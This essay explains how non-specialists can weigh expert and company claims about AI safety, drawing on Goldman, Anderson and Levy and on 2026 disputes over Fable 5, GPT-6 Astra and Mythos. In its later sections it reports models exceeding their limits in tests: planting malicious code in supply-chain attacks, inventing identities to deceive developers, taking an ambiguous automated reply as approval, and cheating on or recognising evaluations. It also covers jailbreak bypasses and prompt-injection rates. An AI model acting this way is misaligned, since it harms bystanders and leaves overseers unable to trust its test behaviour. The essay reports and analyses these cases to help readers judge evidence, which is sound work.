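White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The donations only partly fit this description, since employees of OpenAI and Google also gave money to Public First. After the Bores race, protests from OpenAI's staff led Brockman to abandon a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president, chief executive and staff plainly didn't all want the same thing, and a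 theory that assumes each company has a single motive will miss such disagreements.

The same donors also gave far more outside the two networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, spent more than $445 million on the election. AI rules may have been one reason for this spending, but all three men have many other political and business interests.

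### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

Leading the Future's donors profit if AI rules are light, and Anthropic may profit if they are strict. Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, because then it would be false both that AI needs stricter rules and that it doesn't. A motive can explain why someone speaks, which facts they choose and when they publish, but whether the statement is true depends on the facts.

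## How a non-specialist can judge the speakers

Most people who follow these disputes can't test a model themselves, but they still have to form a view when Anthropic says a jailbreak is minor and a White House adviser says it is serious. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone with no knowledge of a subject and no time to learn it can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts is more credible.

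Goldman compares the problem with that of a juror. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. In the same spirit, he lists five sources of evidence about people who claim specialist knowledge:

1. the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials
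4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposed steps for citizens to use in judging scientific testimony. First, they should rank each speaker's expertise, from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists from other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. They should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, invented data or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. They should also ask whether the speaker answers objections, shares data and submits work to other specialists before taking it to the press. Finally, they should look for a consensus among the experts who pass these checks, accept it if there is one, and otherwise suspend judgment. Anderson tried the criteria on global warming and found them "easy for anyone of ordinary education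 with access to the Web".

They are harder to use on a dispute like the Fable 5 one. Climate scientists have published their research for decades, whereas the evidence about Fable 5 was mainly one unpublished report, and the ban lasted 18 days. Experts who had not seen the evidence could not form a consensus. Anderson's advice would then be to suspend judgment. That is sensible for a newspaper reader but not much help to a company that must decide whether to keep using the model.

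### How far a statement should change your mind

A statement is good evidence if the speaker is much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, the listener learns nothing from the statement about whether it is true. The examples below use invented numbers, and their results depend on those numbers.

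Suppose a listener's starting estimate, or prior, is a 30% chance that a new model is safe. The company then says the model is safe. It would be 95% likely to say so if the model were safe and 80% likely if it weren't, because it wants to sell the model and may not have noticed the problem. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would be safe, and the company would give assurances for 285 of them. It would also give assurances for 560 of the 700 unsafe models. Only 285 of the 845 assurances, or about 34%, would be correct, so the company's statement should raise the listener's estimate by only about four percentage points.

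The listener would learn more from a missing assurance. Only 15 of the safe models would lack one, compared with 140 of the unsafe ones, so a model without an assurance would have about a 10% chance of being safe.

In a different case, someone reports a fault in a model and the listener again starts at 30%, this time for the chance that the fault is real. The company would be 30% likely to admit a real fault and 2% likely to admit one that didn't exist. Out of 1,000 reports, 300 would be real and 700 false, and the company would admit 90 of the real faults and 14 of the false ones. An admission therefore raises the estimate to 90 out of 104, or about 87%. The admission's likelihood ratio is 15, compared with about 1.2 for the assurance.

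An admission is a statement against interest, meaning that it harms the speaker if people believe it. OpenAI conceded that an internal team had seen signs of its agents' behaviour in May, weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The US government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Each concession weakened the speaker's own case, and neither party had an obvious reason to make it if it were false.

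A developer that says its model can break into company networks seems to be admitting a danger, but it is also advertising a powerful product. Suppose it would be 30% likely to say this if the danger were real, and 20% likely if it weren't, because the publicity is useful. A reader who previously thought the danger 30% likely should then raise that estimate only to 39%. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview was partly this kind of statement, so it needed outside confirmation, and UK AISI's tests provided some.

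A single disclosure can contain both statements that promote a company and admissions that don't. When OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it revealed an embarrassing failure but also showed how capable the agents were. It also admitted that staff had repaired the agents' package store and let the tests resume, which had no promotional value.

A reader can believe an admission without assuming it is complete. OpenAI's first statement about the Australian Medicare portal, for example, left out that its agent had taken credentials.

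Specific assurances can be more informative than vague ones. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that 1,000 hours of testing had revealed no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anyone who found one could have embarrassed the company by publishing it, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful than if it had only said that it took safety seriously.

### Arguments and credentials

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. But Goldman thinks a novice can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some evidence that the first side knows more. Anderson similarly distrusts an expert who keeps repeating a claim without addressing objections to it.

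A non-specialist can check whether a speaker answers objections. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, did badly on this test. Anthropic explained why it could not reach a model once it was installed. The Pentagon never contradicted that explanation, and Michael soon discussed only the risk from updates. A reader who knew nothing about software could see that the objection had gone unanswered.

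A non-specialist would still have been wrong to conclude that Michael's side must lose. The appeals court in Washington upheld one of the two designations on grounds that did not depend on Anthropic having access to installed models. Losing an exchange is evidence against the argument made in it, but other arguments may support the same conclusion. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching, and the companies and agencies in these disputes all employ lawyers and press officers.

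Credentials can mislead when they come from a neighbouring field. Yann LeCun is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, so he ranks near the top of Anderson's scale on questions about how AI models learn. But the alarm over Mythos Preview, which he dismissed, was partly about whether the model could break into computer networks. On that question he is closer to a scientist from another field with some relevant expertise. The testers at UK AISI are less famous, but they had tested the model's ability to do this. LeCun's reputation is a good reason to listen to his argument that cheaper models could do similar work, but it can't replace a comparison of the models.

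### What a hundred signatures add

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more when his followers repeat it, however many there are.

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they have investigated separately. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). Hearing the claim from that expert should raise a 30% estimate that it is true to 56%. If a second, equally reliable expert investigates separately and agrees, the estimate rises to 79%. If the second expert only repeats the first, it stays at 56%, even after a hundred repetitions. Even an expert who agrees with the first only 40% of the time adds nothing if that figure is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

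Experts who talk to each other can still provide separate evidence. If one checks a colleague's reasoning for flaws and then agrees, that agreement is further evidence, because the check could have led to disagreement.

Readers need to take the same care with the many signatures on Alex Stamos's open letter against the Fable 5 ban. The letter made several claims, and the signers were not equally well placed to support all of them. A headline like The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* makes it easy to miss this and count each signature as another expert confirming the facts.

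According to SC Media, the letter stated that the jailbreak "only enabled secure code review". Katie Moussouris had read Amazon's report and could judge this claim, but by her account the other signers had not. The signatures therefore represent roughly one independent reading of the evidence for it. Moussouris also wrote that professionals would stake their reputations on the conviction that "whatever the paper says", it was not worth weakening the country's defences. If they would have signed regardless of the report's contents, their signatures are not evidence of what it found.

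Although the signers belonged to one profession and wanted to keep their tools, their signatures are better evidence of what rival models can do, because many of them knew this from their own work. They were also well qualified to say that the ban made their work harder.

Goldman adds that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. The public would have learned more about Fable 5 from one laboratory that tried Amazon's technique on difficult, undiscovered flaws and published the results than from another hundred signatures.

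### Interest and access

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that they distorted their results. But it is a reason to look harder at a favourable result when the product's maker has paid for the study.

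If one of two rival experts is clearly biased, the other isn't, and a novice has nothing else to go on, Goldman would trust the unbiased one. Most of the AI disputes don't involve such a pair. Andy Jassy, the Amazon chief executive who told officials about the Fable 5 bypass, had interests on both sides, but he also had access to the evidence because Amazon's researchers had found the bypass.

In mid-June, the only people known to have Amazon's report were at Amazon, at Anthropic or in the government, except for Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen. A reader who ignored everyone with a possible bias would have had to rely on people who had not read the report. Taken further, this approach leads to what a Reuters Institute paper (2026) calls "epistemic nihilism", the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

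A non-specialist can ask what the speaker's interests would have led them to say whether or not it was true. Jassy's warning threatened the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which makes it more credible than a similar warning from a competitor. But he also had an interest in pleasing officials, which takes away some of that credibility, especially if they had asked for Amazon's opinion first.

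A whole profession can also share a bias, and Goldman considers this harder for outsiders to detect. For example, researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. METR and UK AISI have no models to sell, but both can probably raise money more easily when people worry about AI. If they agree that a model is dangerous, an outsider should still check whether they ran separate tests.

### Track records

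Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An expert who repeatedly passes such checks probably knows something others don't.

Readers can partly check a prediction by Jack Clark of Anthropic. In April 2026 he expected Chinese open-weight equivalents of Mythos to take more than a year. By July, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had completed somewhat more often. If that counts as equivalent, Clark underestimated the speed of progress, which is the opposite of what his critics accuse him of. If it doesn't, his prediction may still prove correct. He didn't say how similar the models had to be, so both his admirers and his critics can claim that the result supports them.

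Clark's earlier record is just as hard to judge. He worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 gradually out of caution, which a critic can call a false alarm and a defender can say gave people time to prepare.

Claims about conduct often leave a clearer record, because documents come out later. OpenAI's first accounts of both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach were more flattering than its later ones, so readers should expect damaging additions to its first account of the next incident. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic that the government later conceded had no basis in the statute. In 2024, Anthropic's security chief gave an example of a flaw that the model had apparently invented. Readers can use these records to decide which parts of a speaker's next statement to check first, but the records don't prove that the statement will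 be false.

### Can novices apply these tests at all?

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's criteria fail when people most need them. Scientists constantly have to rely on one another, so only someone who knows the field can tell when their agreement is too dependent to count as evidence. Both sides of a dispute accuse each other of bias, and both can usually find people with impressive credentials. Track records settle easy disputes quickly, so in the disputes that last, people tend to disagree about the track records too. A well-funded campaign can also supply fluent speakers. Levy compares a novice who decides such questions to an expert who makes confident claims about someone else's field, a mistake philosophers call epistemic trespassing.

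Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the researchers they employ, and someone who distrusts those universities will trust researchers at other institutions instead. In the Fable 5 dispute, a supporter of the administration might begin by trusting David Sacks, and a security engineer by trusting Stamos. Each could then point to credentials, allies and the other side's motives, and become more confident.

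This is a serious objection to using the criteria to decide a technical question, but a weaker one to many of the checks described above, which need little technical knowledge. Anyone can ask whether the signers of a letter have read the report they are discussing, or count the days between OpenAI's discovery of a breach and its e-mail to the Australian government. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony and that reminders to check funding or credentials can help. But these checks are better at revealing that a speaker deserves less trust than at showing who is right. None of them would show what Fable 5 could do with a difficult software flaw, and a novice who makes them still has to trust the journalists and court records that supply the facts.

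Levy would put more effort into changing people's surroundings than into teaching them to judge experts, an approach Levy calls "epistemic environmentalism" in a later article. For AI, a testing body that published its results and was protected from political pressure would fit that approach well.

The philosopher Johnny Brennan suggested that people also examine how they choose experts. He later agreed with two critics, in an exchange on the site of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, that even his "already reserved optimism" about novices needed tempering. His suggestion is still useful. Someone convinced by Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, for example, could ask whether they would have accepted similar tests of Grok from xAI with unpublished prompts. A person who dismissed the Fable 5 tests because Anthropic ran them could ask whether they would have been as quick to dismiss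 an official's unpublished evidence.

### Five questions about a speaker

The order matters, because an honest and independent speaker who hasn't seen the evidence can't say much about it.

1. **Access:** Has the speaker seen the model, the logs or the original report, or only someone else's account?
2. **Interest:** Would the speaker probably have said the same thing if the opposite were true?
3. **Independence:** Did the people who agree with the speaker check the claim separately, and could they have reached a different answer?
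4. **Record:** When documents or test results came out later, how well did the speaker's earlier statements hold up?
5. **Willingness to be tested:** Has the speaker said what would prove the claim wrong, and let someone else choose where to look?

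## How a non-specialist can read the technical claim

Even a reader who trusts a speaker has to work out what the speaker has claimed. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the model needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and $50 of computing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Both reports can be right, since the lower figures presumably describe the fastest run and the median describes a typical one, but they make the attack seem very different in difficulty. Six questions can help a reader spot such differences in any safety claim.

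### What kind of claim is it?

Developers often put capability, safeguard and conduct claims side by side, although each needs different evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a list that includes both a capability claim, that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale, and a safeguard claim, that it resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that it now monitors customers' sessions for misbehaviour by the model, which is a conduct claim. It does not follow from the "Critical" rating that any customer can get a working attack out of Astra, or from the better jailbreak resistance that Astra is worse at hacking.

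OpenAI's list also describes Astra as "better aligned" than Sol, which roughly means it is better at staying within the limits people set. This comes closest to a safeguard claim, because training a model to respect limits is one way of protecting people from it. But a jailbreak can't test it, since the worry is what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A tester has to give the model a legitimate task, leave a forbidden shortcut open and see whether the model takes it.

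### Compared with what?

The claim that a model beats scientists at laboratory troubleshooting can be true on one test and false on another, depending on the tasks and the experts used for comparison. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Astra got 56% right, while 36 virologists had averaged 22%. On 108 questions about mistakes in common laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% that OpenAI treated as a strong expert's score.

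On a third test, about practical know-how, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted only correct answers and 90% when it also counted refusals as correct. The expert mark was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only when refusals were included. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a precaution, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. That is sensible for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't show that Astra could answer 90% of the questions correctly.

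None of these scores measures uplift, because they compare Astra with experts rather than with an amateur who has a search engine. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies of uplift could change its conclusion.

The standard of comparison can also change, as it did for the Log4Shell flaw once every scanner could detect it. Anthropic wants Fable 5's safeguards to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. When a rival releases a stronger model, such a search can move from Anthropic's high-risk group to its low-risk group without any change to Fable 5.

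### Which version did they test, and with which safeguards on?

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The testers gave Astra hacking puzzles that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models wrote the replies to Astra's commands, so it could not reach any real system. Astra could keep working on the puzzle or attack simulated targets outside its assignment.

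*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, meaning it planted malicious code in software other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

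This is good evidence that Astra, without its classifiers, will sometimes attack bystanders to finish a hard task. It does not mean that 29% of customers' sessions end in an attack, because customers use Astra with the classifiers on, and few of them set it hacking puzzles that others have failed to solve. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. But the test didn't measure how often they would succeed, so it isn't evidence that the released product is safe either.

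Astra also often identified its surroundings as possibly fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly identified them as fake, the attack is weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But UK AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly labelled real systems as simulated before attacking them, and it had an example from its own work. AISI says that during a test with real internet access and the developers' classifiers off, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

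Test results depend on the model's instructions as well as the safeguards. OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, gives an earlier result from UK AISI's simulation, in which Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the count fell to 2 of 500. Help Net Security doesn't explain why the later figure of 29.2% is higher than 12%, and a reader who sees both should find out what changed before calling either wrong.

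OpenAI's own test had ranked the models in the opposite order to UK AISI's. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's announcement that Sol strayed beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both rankings can be accurate because the two organisations tempted the models in different ways, so the claim "better aligned" held on OpenAI's test but not on UK AISI's. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

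### How many attempts did they make?

In UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step network attack, and a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10. A model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily produce either result, so these results don't establish that the success rate doubled.

A 95% interval shows how much room chance leaves. If testers see x successes in n attempts, the Wilson interval, a common version, contains every true success rate p for which

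|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. Suppose the true rate behind Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 is 60%. The standard error is then about 15.5 percentage points, and the observed 30% is 1.94 standard errors below the true rate, just inside the limit. If the true rate were 65%, the observed rate would be outside the limit.

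The table applies the formula to several UK AISI results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the count for GPT-5.5, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and test | Result | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 32-step attack | 2 of 10 | 6 to 51% |
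| Mythos Preview, 32-step attack | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Newer Mythos version, 32-step attack | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76 to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, out-of-scope attacks, earlier result | 60 of 499 | 9 to 15% |

The two Mythos results alone don't establish that the success rate rose. If someone assigned the nine successes at random to the twenty attempts, the two groups of ten would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but showing that would take more attempts or other evidence. The intervals also account only for chance, not for a test that gave the model too little computing power or counted cheating as success.

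#### When nothing went wrong

A test with no failures also leaves some doubt. Suppose a model has refused 300 harmful requests in a row. If each request has the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 requests, it gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the model would refuse all 300 requests less than one time in 20.

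Even with a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers deliberately write requests that don't. They study each refusal, change the wording, try again and tell others what works. If one phrasing in a million gets past the model every time, a test of 300 random phrasings would almost certainly miss it. The 1% bound would still be correct for people who choose phrasings at random. But an attacker who finds the right phrasing succeeds on every later attempt, and nobody can use the rule to predict how long the search will take.

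"No universal jailbreak found" means that particular testers, with particular skills, tools and hours, didn't find one. The result is stronger evidence of safety if the testers could adapt their attacks to the model's answers. UK AISI has measured the effort involved. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These figures give an idea of how much effort an attack takes, without suggesting that no attack exists.

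OpenAI uses another good method in one of its Astra tests. An automated attacker adjusts its approach over several exchanges, and the model passes only if it resists all n attacks. This reflects the situation of a developer facing determined attackers better than an average over separate requests would. OpenAI ran this test without the extra safeguards that protect the released product, so it measures only one layer of protection.

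### What do the limiting words cover?

UK AISI concluded that the two Astra models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Almost every word in that sentence limits the claim:

- "Compromise" meant recovering a scrambled form of one administrator's password.
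- "Simulated" meant a small network with no real users, no cloud services and no security team responding to alarms.
- "Hardened" meant strong access controls and automated protection, but the testers had to turn off a Windows security feature, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- "No known attack path" meant that the testers hadn't planted one. A router error nevertheless let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

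Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so not every test condition made the attack easier. OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. That response is about safeguards and doesn't contradict the finding about the model's capabilities.

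Percentages have limiting words too. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies only to Amazon's technique. A developer can train a classifier on many examples of one technique until it recognises nearly all of them, but it may still miss a request that uses a different technique to reach the same goal.

Astra's results on prompt injection, the kind of hijacking that CAISI tried on DeepSeek's agents, show how much the choice of attacks matters. The model resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks. But Gooding reports that Gray Swan, an outside testing company, estimated that attackers succeeded in 8.5% of cases when they had 15 attempts at each scenario. If each attempt had only the failure rate OpenAI measured, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Repetition explains part of the gap, and differences in the attacks and test conditions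 probably explain the rest.

### Can anyone repeat it?

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can write attacks on known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Customers can't repeat this result because OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards that customers get.

The score may also reflect memory, since Astra could have read about the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known one and used that instead. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it addressed this concern by building an internal version with 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and that Astra still did much better than Sol on it. The internal version is a fairer test of skill, but outsiders cannot check the result.

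To check a score, an outsider also needs the transcripts, which record what the model did during the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists how often five models broke the rules of UK AISI's hacking tests, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers overstate a model's skill if they count a forbidden shortcut as a solution. UK AISI says that its staff review the transcripts by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results, but outsiders can't confirm this without the transcripts.

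If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a second laboratory that repeats the test may get the same misleading result. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found references to being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of how Astra behaves outside those tests.

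### Reading the statements of 12 June

The US government had not published its order on the evening it restricted Fable 5, so readers had to learn the government's reasoning largely from Anthropic's statement, which also contained the company's reply. The table applies the six questions to this exchange.

| Question | What a reader could tell on 12 June | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim? | Both sides made safeguard claims. Anthropic added a capability claim about rival models and a conduct claim that the government had given only verbal evidence | Conflicting accounts of that day's calls |
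| Compared with what? | Anthropic compared the finding with GPT-5.5, but not with Mythos 5 | Anthropic's tests of more models, still without Mythos 5 |
| Which version? | The public Fable 5, with its safeguards on | A new classifier before the model's return |
| How many attempts? | "Thousands of hours" of red-teaming, one reported technique, no counts | Still no count of attempts with the technique |
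| Which limiting words? | No "universal" jailbreak "yet", no "Mythos-specific uplift" | Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw |
| Can anyone repeat it? | No, because the report and prompts were unpublished | One outside expert read the report, which stayed unpublished |

Officials said a bypass existed and Anthropic said nobody had found a universal one, and a careful reader could have noticed that day that both claims could be true. Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and didn't deny that it worked, so it was reasonable to conclude that someone had got some unwanted help with finding flaws from the product the public was using. The red-teaming hours showed that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually.

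A non-specialist could not tell how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 covered only the "level of capability displayed" in the report, on flaws that Anthropic called relatively simple. The company said only that it believed this report was the basis of the order, so it and the government might have been discussing different findings. Anthropic also warned that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases. This was a policy argument, and it depended on officials treating any narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, which outsiders could not check without the letter.

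Press reports over the following days traced the order to Amazon's finding, which removed any doubt that the two sides were discussing the same finding. Katie Moussouris's review supported Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but the exploit code showed that the company's first description had been incomplete. A reader who suspended judgment on 12 June about what the bypass could do with harder flaws still had no published test to rely on in December.
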